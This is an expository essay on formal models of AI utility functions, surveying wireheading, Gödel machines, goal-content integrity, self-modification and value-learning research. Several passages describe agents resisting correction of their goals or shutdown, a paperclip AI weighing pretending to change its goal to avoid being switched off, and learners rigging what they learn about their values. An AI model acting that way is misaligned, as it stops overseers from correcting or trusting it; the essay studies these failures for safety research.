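The argument depends on a switch that moves unpredictably. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing by keeping its observations accurate. He also says that he offers examples, not a proof that a broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. The model must also be right about what matters. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

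Another difficulty is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has a model. Hibbard proposes writing specifications, such as a person's name, address and photographs, which the agent later matches to something in its learned model. For a goal like "John Smith is healthy", the agent has to find both John Smith and his health in that model. If nothing matches, or several things do, the agent fails or keeps searching. The match may also change as the agent learns, so new evidence can redirect its efforts from one person to another even though the specification stays the same. Hibbard thinks designers know enough about the physical world to write workable specifications, but says the method is impossible for an agent whose designer knows nothing about its environment.

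Some writers on the risks of advanced AI assume an agent of roughly this kind. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets reinforcement learners aside, partly because they may hijack their own reward, and considers an AI with "a utility function that encodes value for states of affairs". But a utility function can be about states of affairs and still favour delusion. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a utility function that takes as input the true state of the world, including any device that alters the agent's reward, and returns the altered reward. An agent with this function maximises its utility by fixing its reward at 1, even though it accurately models what it is doing. Hibbard replied, fairly, that his utility functions are different in spirit, but the formalism also allows this one.

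### A goal with no best plan

Ring and Orseau proposed four separate utility functions and Hibbard proposed his own, whereas Wyeth and Hutter developed a version of AIXI that allows a much wider class. They did so partly because AIXI might seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards it received, so a utility function that users could specify might be useful for safety. Their agent can live forever, and its utility function U assigns a number to each infinite history. They require U to be continuous to guarantee that the agent has a best policy.

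Continuity here means that the best and worst utilities a history could still end up with converge as the history grows, so the distant future matters less and less. Discounted rewards satisfy this condition. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, everything after the tenth step can change the total by at most 1/1,024.

Wyeth and Hutter give an example of a utility function that is not continuous. An agent can wait or claim a prize, and it can claim the prize only once. If it claims the prize at step t, its utility is 1 − 1/t, and if it never does, its utility is 0.

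| Step at which it claims the prize | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 |
| Never | 0 |

Stopping one step later is always better, so no policy is optimal. An agent that waits whenever waiting offers more will wait forever and get nothing. The condition fails because even after a million steps of waiting, the agent could still end up with 0 or nearly 1.

The designer could tell the agent to accept anything within 0.001 of the limit, which would let it stop at step 1,000. Or the designer could multiply the prize by 0.9 for every step, which would make step 4 the best time to stop. But this discounting changes the agent's goal, because it replaces a perfectly patient agent with an impatient one.

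Continuity is sufficient for an optimal policy to exist, but not necessary. The goal "keep the plant alive forever" also fails the condition, because however long the plant has lived, it could still die tomorrow. Yet if daily watering always keeps the plant alive, watering it every day is optimal.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

AIXI's hypotheses create another problem for a general utility function. They must include some programs that print observations for a while and then never print another, because AIXI has no general way to identify and exclude them. As a result, the probabilities AIXI assigns to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1.

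The missing probability is easy to handle for a reward maximizer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treats it as the chance that the agent dies, keeping the rewards it has already received and getting no more. But a utility function defined only on infinite histories doesn't assign a value to a history that stops after three steps, so someone has to choose that value.

Wyeth and Hutter discuss several ways to handle the missing probability. The designer can treat it as the chance that the history ends, and assign a utility to every possible ending. Or the designer can treat it as ignorance, since events may continue after a program stops predicting. The agent could then assume the worst possible continuation, or it could ignore the programs that have stopped predicting and scale up the probabilities from the others.

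The choice can reverse the agent's decision. In one of their examples, a safe action pays 1. A risky action pays 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the history stops before the payment. The weights on successive steps are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An agent that always takes the safe action has a value of 1. The value of always taking the risky one depends on how the agent treats the missing probability:

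| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always taking the risk | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| The history ends and the agent keeps what it has earned | 0.67 | Safe |
| The worst possible payments follow, which are 1 per step | 1.33 | Risky |
| The agent ignores it and scales up the rest | 2 | Risky |

If a payment of 0 had been possible, the worst continuation would have been a string of zeros, and the first two rows would have agreed. Wyeth and Hutter prove that they agree whenever rewards are never negative and can be 0. The choice between them therefore makes no difference with AIXI's usual rewards, but it can matter with other utility functions.

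The zero point of reward also matters in the first row. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, the safe action gives a reward of −2 and the risky one −1. The difference between them is the same as before, but the agent now prefers the risk, with a value of −0.33 against −2. Adding a constant to the utility of every history would change nothing, but here a history that stops early has 3 subtracted fewer times. This gives the agent a reason to end its history, and Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on the suicidal behaviour of agents with negative rewards.

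*I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, an informal account of this research, calls the death reading "a little forced". AIXI could predict that its hardware will be destroyed and still expect observations afterwards, such as endless blackness. A program may also stop producing output at a point unrelated to danger. This is a good reason to doubt that missing probability measures the risk of death, but it doesn't show what an agent should do instead. According to the same account, there is no obvious philosophical reason to assume the worst, but doing so has a mathematical advantage. For suitable utility functions, a computer can approximate the resulting values from below, which may not be possible if the designer assigns arbitrary utilities to histories that end.

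### How free the choice is

Wyeth and Hutter's conditions restrict the form of U but not which histories it can rank highest. If U runs from 0 to 1 and is continuous, then 1 − U is continuous too. For every agent that their theory allows, it therefore also allows one with the same world model that ranks complete histories in the opposite order. World models and goals can still be combined almost freely when utility replaces reward. The goals that the conditions exclude, such as waiting for an ever-larger prize, are no kinder or crueller than the rest.

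Choosing a U that represents a particular goal is much harder. To write "healthy plants" as a function of histories, someone must add either a description of what a healthy plant looks like through a camera or a specification that will pick out plants in a model nobody has seen yet. The specification may fail even if the model is excellent. According to the informal account of Wyeth and Hutter's research, AIXI's programs may leave out the details of anything AIXI doesn't perceive, so a specification of a human being might match nothing in them. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, which introduces the paper, Wyeth calls the paper an early version without complete proofs and says he doesn't imagine it is easy to write a utility function that is both safe and useful.

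## Keeping the same utility function through self-modification

In Dewey's formula and in Wyeth and Hutter's, the agent cannot change U. A real robot might be able to, because it would store U in its own memory and could learn to reprogram itself. Dewey remarked that his agent would not rewrite U, and other researchers have worked out when this is true of agents that can rewrite almost everything else about themselves. *Ethics for Self-Improving Machines* (2011), for example, splits an AI's thinking into a world model and a utility function. An AI with this design could replace its whole world model with a better one and still rank outcomes as before, as long as both models can describe those outcomes.

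### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine starts with two subprograms. One interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning program, even a poor one. The other, a proof searcher, looks for provable improvements to the whole machine. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code (including the proof searcher), whatever the designer knows about the environment, the rewards and costs of various events, and the utility function u. Schmidhuber normally takes u to be the expected total reward for the rest of the machine's lifetime, but a designer can combine the same knowledge of the environment with any formally defined utility function, such as reward in the worst case.

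The proof searcher runs many small programs, each of which tries to build a proof and can propose a replacement for the current code. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording something the machine has observed in its own memory, which keeps false steps out. The machine adopts a replacement only after proving a "target theorem" of this form:

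u(switching at time t) > u(not switching at time t)

It only has to prove which number is larger, not calculate either one. It then checks that it can still switch by time t and hands control to the new program.

A machine that doesn't switch keeps searching and may find something better. Suppose switching now would bring an expected total reward of 100. Continuing the search would find a program worth 120, but the machine would lose 30 in rewards while it searched. Waiting is then worth 90, so the target theorem is true. If the machine would lose only 10, waiting is worth 110 and the target theorem is false. Schmidhuber's main theorem is the general result that, if the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative.

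The machine may rewrite its learning program, its axioms and its proof searcher. Its intelligence is only a means of maximizing u, so if it can earn the most reward by repeating one simple action forever as fast as possible, it may delete the proof searcher and become, in Schmidhuber's word, "dumb".

It can also rewrite u, but only if it proves that the new function is better according to the old one. Suppose a delivery robot's utility function counts parcels delivered and subtracts points for damage, using a formula that takes an hour to evaluate. Switching to a quick approximation might let the robot deliver more parcels in good condition, so the change would score higher under the old function. Switching to a function that gives full marks for standing still would not. After a permitted change, the new function becomes the standard for the next one, but Schmidhuber points out that the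 proof for each rewrite must also account for the later rewrites it leads to. The original u therefore governs the whole series, provided that everything the machine proves is true.

This protects u whether or not it is a good goal. A machine whose u is total reward has the same final goal as AIXI. In one of his sample axioms, Schmidhuber assumes that only external inputs can change the bits that record reward. Without this kind of assumption, the machine might prove that its best rewrite is one that sets those bits itself.

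### Why a rational system would protect its goal

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions, even if nobody designed them to. An AI that can change its own software has a reason to make itself more efficient, because a faster algorithm will help it at every later step. But an accidental change to its goal will also affect every later step. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, he imagines an agent that loves books. If an arsonist tricked it into adopting the goal of burning them, it would work against everything it now values, so it has a strong reason to prevent this.

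The argument depends on which goal the agent uses to make the comparison. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, give the example of a paperclip-making AI that considers making thumbtacks instead. Since it hasn't switched yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it will probably keep its old goal.

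Omohundro also thinks that AI systems will make their goals explicit, even if their designers left those goals implicit in an algorithm. A system that expects its later versions to rewrite themselves has to make its goals clear to them. If he is right, self-improvement would produce the separation between knowledge and goals that most formal models assume. It would also make the goal easier for an engineer to find and replace, although the system would try to prevent the replacement.

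His second reason is that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. This reason is weaker support for an explicit utility function. Bostrom notes that an agent with inconsistent probabilities may lose little if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them, and that correcting them takes effort. Even a perfectly consistent agent does not need to store a utility function, as the one-line umbrella program shows.

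Bostrom calls his version of the argument "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. This doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which the agent should drop whenever it learns of a better means. He considers goal-content integrity more fundamental than survival for software, which can move between computers and make exact copies of itself. Deleting a paperclip-making program does little to hinder its goal if a copy keeps running.

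### When changing a goal helps to achieve it

If an agent protects its final goal only as a means to achieving it, then it will change the goal whenever that would achieve it better. Bostrom describes four kinds of situation in which this could happen:

| Reason for the change | Example |
|---|---|
| Social signalling | An agent makes honouring its agreements a final goal, and lets others verify this, so that they will trade with it |
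| Others' preferences | An agent that wants to please its owner adopts the goals that the owner would like it to have |
| Preferences about its own goals | An agent's final goal is to become the kind of agent that compassion motivates |
| Storage costs | An agent deletes a part of its utility function that it will almost certainly never need |

Omohundro had listed three similar exceptions. His version of the third row is an agent whose utility is the total time its stored utility function equals zero. It can do well only by overwriting that function. He thought that nobody was likely to want such a system and that the storage problem was also unlikely. He was most interested in an exception he credits to Carl Shulman, in which an agent adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and shows this to its enemies to deter attacks.

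Miller and colleagues examine this kind of case in detail. Suppose a paperclip-making AI expects its programmers to switch it off unless it comes to care about them. If it keeps its present goal, it has a 10% chance of surviving to make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips, an expected 100 tonnes. If it changes its goal to give equal weight to the programmers' wishes, it will certainly survive and make 500 tonnes. Judged by its original goal, changing is five times as good as staying the same.

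The AI would do even better if it could keep its old goal and pretend to have changed. In the paper's opening story, the AI considers this but decides that the programmers would probably catch it. A promise wouldn't be enough either, because the AI would break it once it no longer feared being switched off, and the programmers would realize this. The exception therefore applies only if other agents can see at least part of the utility function.

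Miller and colleagues think that such changes contradict a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, meant to hold in every environment. They suggest that AIs with many equally powerful rivals might all have to adopt almost the same utility function to survive. They accept a weaker version, which requires only that each combination of intelligence and goals be possible in some environment.

Their argument is a good reason to doubt that every goal would last in a competitive world. But it doesn't show that knowledge leads an agent to better goals. The AI in the story starts caring about people because this will produce more paperclips. If it knew just as much but had nobody to fear, it would have no such reason to change.

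People seem less protective of their final goals than these agents are. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to have a child and expects to love it for its own sake, though they don't much like children now. He suggests they may already want to become a person who cares about someone in this way, or want experiences that parenthood would bring. Adopting the new goal would then serve an existing one, as in the table. But he also thinks people often let their goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are.

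### Three ways to value a changed self

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out how an agent must evaluate its future for Omohundro's argument to succeed. In their model, each action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it also chooses the utility function that it will use at the next step. (In another version, it chooses its next policy directly.) They compare three kinds of agent:

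- A hedonistic agent scores future events with the utility functions it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores them with its current utility function, but predicts its future actions as if changing itself would not affect them.
- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, and correctly predicts how a changed version of itself would act.

One of their examples is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the program has two games left and values each win at 1. It wins 60% of games when it tries. After the change, every move would seem equally good, so it would move at random and win only 10%. It plays the first game properly whether or not it makes the change, but if it makes the change during that game, the new function scores the result.

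| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the games | Who it expects to play the second game | Score for keeping its goal | Score for changing | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Its present self | 1.2 | 2 | Changes |
| Hedonistic, with foresight | The new one | Its changed self | 1.2 | 2 | Changes |
| Ignorant | The current one | Its present self | 1.2 | 1.2 | Either |
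| Realistic | The current one | Its changed self | 1.2 | 0.7 | Keeps its goal |

In every row, the change would really reduce the expected number of wins from 1.2 to 0.7. The hedonistic agent with foresight predicts this but doesn't care, because the new function gives it 1 for a loss. The ignorant agent cares about winning but expects to play the second game as well as before. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal.

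The ignorant agent may damage itself by accident, much as a Mars rover could drive into a rock and break its computer. Everitt and colleagues consider the hedonistic agent more dangerous. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, and it might be hard to stop. In milder cases, it wouldn't care whether anyone shut it down.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every action its later versions actually take will also be optimal by the original utility function. Hibbard proved a weaker result in 2012, that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. His result does not rule out harmful self-modification by other optimal policies, and Everitt and colleagues note that it holds even for ignorant agents.

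The theorem guarantees only that the agent's behaviour is preserved, not its stored utility function. A realistic agent could replace the function with another that always leads to the same choices. It could also rewrite itself to play terribly in chess positions that arise only after moves it never makes. This does no harm unless a hardware fault causes it to make one of those moves.

The theorem also doesn't rule out self-delusion. A realistic chess program that values the wins its interface reports could keep its utility function unchanged and make the interface report false wins, much as the goal-seeking agent used the delusion box.

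The theorem is compatible with Bostrom's exceptions because Everitt and colleagues assume that modifications don't affect what the agent observes, and that its utility function gives no weight to the modifications themselves. In their model, nobody can reward an agent for having a certain goal, the agent cannot have preferences about its own goals, and storing a complicated utility function uses no resources.

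A realistic agent will resist if its designers find a mistake in its utility function and try to correct it. It may also remove features they added on purpose. For example, designers might make an agent occasionally try random actions so that it learns more about its environment. If this lowers the agent's expected utility, it has a reason to rewrite itself without them. Similarly, if the designers want its utility function to change as it learns, the agent may turn off that learning.

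### Proofs, errors and tests

The agents in this model know exactly what each modification will do. A Gödel machine, by contrast, has to prove that a modification is worthwhile. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove.

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, creates a more specific difficulty. Suppose the machine is considering a successor that uses the same axioms and takes an action whenever it has proved the action safe. The machine can't check all of those actions in advance, so it needs a general proof that any action the axioms prove safe is safe. But by Löb's theorem, a system of axioms like this can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. The machine could therefore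 approve only the actions that it can prove safe individually. It could instead approve a successor with weaker axioms, if its own axioms are strong enough to prove the weaker ones reliable. But that successor would face the same difficulty and would have to choose still weaker axioms for the next one.

Schmidhuber answers the worry about later rewrites by saying that the proof of a target theorem already covers them. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the machine can find such a proof. He suggests that the machine might easily prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. Even then, it seems to need some assurance that finding and acting on later proofs sooner will be good. If it never finds a target theorem, which Schmidhuber admits can happen, it misses improvements but keeps its original code and its goal.

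An agent that accepts rewrites without proof has the opposite problem. Suppose each rewrite has a 1% chance of introducing an unnoticed error into the utility function. The chance that the original function survives 100 rewrites is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After an error, the agent would judge further changes by the corrupted function, so it would protect that function as carefully as it had protected the original.

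*ACI 4 Seed AI is the new perpetual motion machine*, a forum post, concludes that no rational agent can preserve its utility function for as long as it wants, because every safeguard is imperfect. This is true if the risk per rewrite stays the same and the agent never stops rewriting itself. But if the agent gets better at checking and halves the risk each time, starting from 1%, the chance of ever losing the original function stays below 2%. The conclusion therefore depends on how quickly the agent's checking improves, not only on whether its safeguards are imperfect.

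An agent can also test changes after making them, as in Schmidhuber's earlier "success-story algorithm". His learners could modify their own learning methods, and the algorithm periodically undid any modification that had not led to faster reward over the learner's life so far. He reports that they solved a complex task while observing only part of their environment. The reward came from outside the learner, so rewriting its methods did not change the measure of success. But the algorithm could evaluate a modification only by its results so far, so it would keep one that raised rewards for a thousand steps and was going to lower them afterwards.

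## Agents that are uncertain of their utility function

To give an agent a reason to keep learning what to pursue, a designer can make the learning part of its goal, as Dewey did with the value learner in *Learning What to Value*. This agent holds probabilities over a pool of utility functions and can learn to maximize any of them, provided its designers tell it what counts as evidence about which one is right. It scores an action as follows:

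Σ_h P₁(h) × Σ_U P₂(U | h) × U(h)

P₁ is the world model, which gives the probability of each complete history h if the agent takes the action now. U is any utility function in the pool, and P₂(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one, given everything that happens in h.

Suppose a robot has one garden bed to plant and is unsure whether its job is to grow vegetables or flowers. It gives a probability of 0.6 to a utility function that assigns 1 to vegetables and 0 to flowers, and 0.4 to one with those values reversed. Planting vegetables without asking has an expected utility of 0.6. The robot could also ask the owner first, which lowers utility by 0.1 under either function. Under P₂, the owner's answer settles which function is correct, so the robot will plant the right thing after asking, and the expected utility of asking is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The robot would ask as long as doing so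 lowered utility by less than 0.4.

This works because the robot scores each possible future with the probabilities it will have in that future. If it used its present probabilities, it would expect to plant vegetables 60% of the time, which it now values at 0.6, and flowers 40% of the time, which it now values at 0.4. Asking would then score 0.36 + 0.16 − 0.1 = 0.42, and the robot would not ask. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) warns that designers can easily make this mistake without noticing.

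### The rule for what counts as evidence

Now suppose the owner answers "flowers" but has planted vegetables in that bed every year for ten years. A robot whose P₂ depends only on what the owner says becomes certain that the goal is flowers, while one whose P₂ depends only on what the owner has done becomes certain that it is vegetables. The two robots learn different goals even though they have the same P₁ and the same history. They agree on the facts of gardening and psychology, and both can predict that the owner will complain about a bed of cabbages.

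Designers can therefore still combine the inputs freely, but the inputs are now P₁ and P₂. A designer could write a P₂ that treats the owner's answer as proof of the opposite. More experience would not correct this, because P₂ determines what the robot learns from experience. Armstrong similarly uses "moral fact" for any fact that programmers have told the agent to treat as relevant to its values.

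The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* points out that the formula reduces to something simpler. The inner sum depends only on h, so we can call it W(h):

W(h) = Σ_U P₂(U | h) × U(h)

A value learner is thus an observation-utility maximizer with the fixed utility function W. Evidence changes the robot's opinion about flowers but not W, so updating is also still one-way. If the owner later decides that the robot should have used different evidence, the robot will resist that correction for the same reasons as any other agent with a fixed utility function.

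### Rigged learning

According to the same post, Dewey held that a value learner cannot deliberately raise the probability of one of its utility functions, as long as the distribution over them is well behaved. Ordinary beliefs meet this condition. Suppose the garden robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to vegetables and expects the answer "vegetables" with the same probability. The answer will move its probability to 1 or 0, but the expected value is still 0.6. However, the formula lets a designer choose any P₂, including one that is not well behaved.

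In Armstrong's example, an agent assigns probability 0.5 to valuing cakes and 0.5 to valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it already knows that its programmer would say "cake" if asked. If it asks, it will value only cake, bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay the same, so causing three deaths scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Since this is the higher score, it doesn't ask. Its world model contains the answer, but its P₂ is updated on the answer only once the programmer has given it.

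*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes when this can happen. It calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the right reward function depends only on what the environment is like, so the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it. The process is "unriggable" if no action changes the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the agent might end up with, and "riggable" otherwise.

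Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking brings a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and medicine brings only 1 if medicine is. The evidence rule never changes, but the type of learning depends on what the child believes about the parents:

- If the parents certainly agree, the learning is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact.
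- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the learning is unriggable, because the chance of hearing "banker" is 1/2 whomever the child asks. But the child can influence it. In a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career depends on whom the child asks.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the learning is riggable. The child chooses a career by choosing a parent.

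So designers cannot tell from P₂ alone whether an agent can rig its learning. They also need to know its world model.

A riggable learner may accept a loss under every reward function it might adopt. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking the father yields only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable learner never accepts such a guaranteed loss, and that any riggable process would lead to one after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions.

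Even unriggable learning allows some manipulation. Suppose an agent plays chess as white if a coin lands heads and as black if it lands tails, and is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The probability that it will be rewarded for a white win is 1/2 either way, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so it reverses the rule. Armstrong's 2015 paper had proposed a stricter condition that rules this out by requiring that the agent's actions not change the probability of a utility function given any fact. Reversing the rule violates this condition because, given heads, it changes the probability that the agent is rewarded for a white win from 1 to 0. Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that meets the condition, and thought it might be too strict to be useful.

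One remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent's interference. An agent told to "maximize the reward function that someone will write in this envelope in an hour" can rig the goal by writing in the envelope itself. It can't do so if the goal is to maximize the reward function that someone would have written if the agent had not been turned on. Armstrong and colleagues tested this idea on a small grid, where money gives the banker's reward of 10, a stethoscope gives the doctor's reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.1. The standard agent accepts the first answer it gets, and treats the two reward functions as equally likely if it asks nobody. The counterfactual agent's goal is whatever the mother would say if it went to her, which the researchers also used as the correct answer.

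| What the agents believe | What the standard agent learns to do | Score by its own lights | Its correct score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Each parent may say either | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
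| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

In the third row, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear something it already knows. In the last row, it avoids both parents because it knows what they would say.

Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including the definitions of "asking" and "parent".

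Armstrong's other proposal makes the agent indifferent to changes in its goal. Suppose a robot expects to score 10 if it keeps its present utility function and 3 under a new one. If the function changes, the designers add 7 points, so the robot gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. But it also has no reason to protect the mechanism that delivers the change, and it will sacrifice any amount of what it will value later for a tiny gain now.

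### A game between a person and a robot

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats learning a goal as a two-player game. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's reward function from their behaviour. In the cooperative version, a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, which depends on a number θ that only the human knows. Both know the initial probability of each value of θ. The robot's final goal is always to maximize the human's reward, and it doesn't adopt her desires as its own. If it learns that she wants coffee, it should fetch her some rather than want coffee itself.

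The robot learns about θ by Bayes' rule, using how likely the human would be to act as she did under each value of θ. Its evidence rule therefore comes from its world model, which includes a model of her. This gives it some protection against rigging, which Dewey's formula lacks. For example, Armstrong suggests that an agent might time its questions for when people are tired. If the robot expects a tired human to say yes to anything, it will learn nothing about θ from that answer. A value learner whose P₂ treats every yes as evidence could know that the answer is uninformative and still try to get it.

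In one example, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ is the value of a staple, with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

| Human makes | Her reward from those | Robot then makes | Reward from those | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

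Making two staples would be best if she were working alone. But if she does, a robot that expects her to act that way will conclude only that θ is below 0.5, take the average of 0.25 and make 90 staples. She does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 to show the robot that her preference is weak. In the best joint strategy, she does this whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

The robot can thus learn different things from the same action, depending on what the human would have done with other preferences, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes as a distinctive feature of these games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random reward functions, and the robot did better after a demonstration designed to teach than after an expert one. It learned best when it expected the human to be fairly but not perfectly rational. If it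 expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from her actions, and if it expected perfection, too many reward functions fit the same path.

Researchers now often call these models assistance games. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found an exponentially faster way to solve them that doesn't require the human to be perfectly rational (*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) provides efficient algorithms that let both players learn near-optimal strategies over repeated rounds.

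*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the robot is uncertain which utility function the human has but assumes that she has one. Someone who cannot compare a career in law with one in music may have no θ. The robot would still settle on some estimate, and its model would give it no way to detect that θ did not exist.

### Separating values from errors

A robot also needs to know how people make mistakes. Suppose a woman smokes every day and says she wants to stop. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. Each of these pairs produces everything the smoker does, including what she says:

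| What she values | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Her health | Aims at what she values but often gives in to cravings |
| Ruining her health | Aims at the opposite of what she values, with the same lapses |
| Doing exactly what she does in each situation | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Nothing | Does what she does whatever she values |

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching the smoker for longer cannot reveal her reward function, because the result holds even for an observer who can already predict everything she will do. The observer also cannot rule out a complete reversal of her goals, as expected utility theory would allow, because the observer can no longer assume that people try to get what they value.

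Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't find the right explanation just by choosing the simplest one. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any pair has to reproduce the smoker's behaviour, so this program can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The pairs in the last two rows come close to this minimum because they just copy her behaviour into the reward function or the planner. The second row is about as long as the first because it only reverses two signs.

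They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible first row is longer than the last two. It has to specify how strong each of the smoker's biases is in each situation, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. The proofs also assume a "reasonable" programming language, and "reasonable" is as hard to define here as it was for AIXI. But the reversal of values is troubling even without the unproved part, because a robot that preferred simple explanations would have almost no reason to think that the smoker wants to be healthy rather than ill.

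People make such judgements about each other constantly and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. A designer could build similar assumptions into a robot's evidence rule, for example by having the robot treat calm statements as better evidence than actions during a craving. The result shows that knowing all of people's behaviour is not enough to learn what they value, not that robots cannot learn it.

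### Refining one's own values

People are often unsure of their own values too, and no designer has given them a P₂. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, ask when such a person should stop to think before acting. They use the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, in which an option's value is an average over the ways it could turn out. A person refines an option by dividing it into more specific ones they had not considered.

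Suppose a gardener values growing vegetables at 6 and growing flowers at 5, but hasn't thought about which vegetables to grow. She expects that on reflection she would value one of tomatoes and cabbages at 8 and the other at 4, but she doesn't yet know which. Without reflecting, she is equally likely to grow either. The average is 6, so her present valuation is consistent with what she expects to think later. But if she reflects first, she can choose the one she values at 8, for a gain of 2.

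London and Mohseni prove that refining one's best option has positive expected value under two conditions. The person must think the more specific options might differ in value, and her present valuation must equal the average valuation she expects to have afterwards. By the second condition, if the gardener expected reflection to lower her opinion of vegetables, she should lower it now. This condition resembles the one Armstrong wanted for value learners.

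Reflection takes effort, so an agent should continue only while the expected gain is at least as large as the effort. If successive refinements would bring gains of 2, 1 and 0.4, and each takes 0.5 of effort on the same scale, the agent should stop after two.

It is debatable whether the gardener has learned anything about her final goals. The gain comes from having more options, and London and Mohseni describe refinement as specifying more precisely what a person is already committed to. They contrast this with earlier work by Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot, who treated a person's values as an unknown quantity to estimate from evidence. That approach is closer to a value learner. An agent that wants only paperclips could also refine its goals, for example by discovering that it prefers steel paperclips to plastic ones. The theorem gives no reason to expect that reflection would make it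 care about anything else.

Refinement can sometimes resolve a conflict between values without the agent having to decide how much each one matters. A doctor who must choose between honesty and compassion when giving a bad diagnosis may think of a way to tell the truth that is kinder than silence. London and Mohseni show that this is possible under mild conditions, but not that it will always happen.

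Refinement can also resolve conflicts between people. In London and Mohseni's main example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange, then realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. If each cares about nothing else, both can have everything they want instead of half. London and Mohseni prove that refinement improves the best expected outcome even in some games where one player's gain initially looks like the other's loss, provided the players think it possible that their interests are not exactly opposed. Chess players cannot benefit in this way, because the rules guarantee that one side's win is the other's loss.

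## Goals defined by pointing at human values

A designer who wants an agent to promote what people value can write those values into its utility function, or write a reference to them and leave the agent to find out what they are. Suppose a woman sends a helper to the shops. "Buy milk and eggs" states the contents of the goal. "Buy what is on the list in my pocket" is a pointer-based goal, because it tells the helper where to find the contents. If she has crossed out eggs and written bread, a helper who follows the first instruction literally will buy eggs even after seeing the list. A helper given the second instruction will buy bread instead after reading the list.

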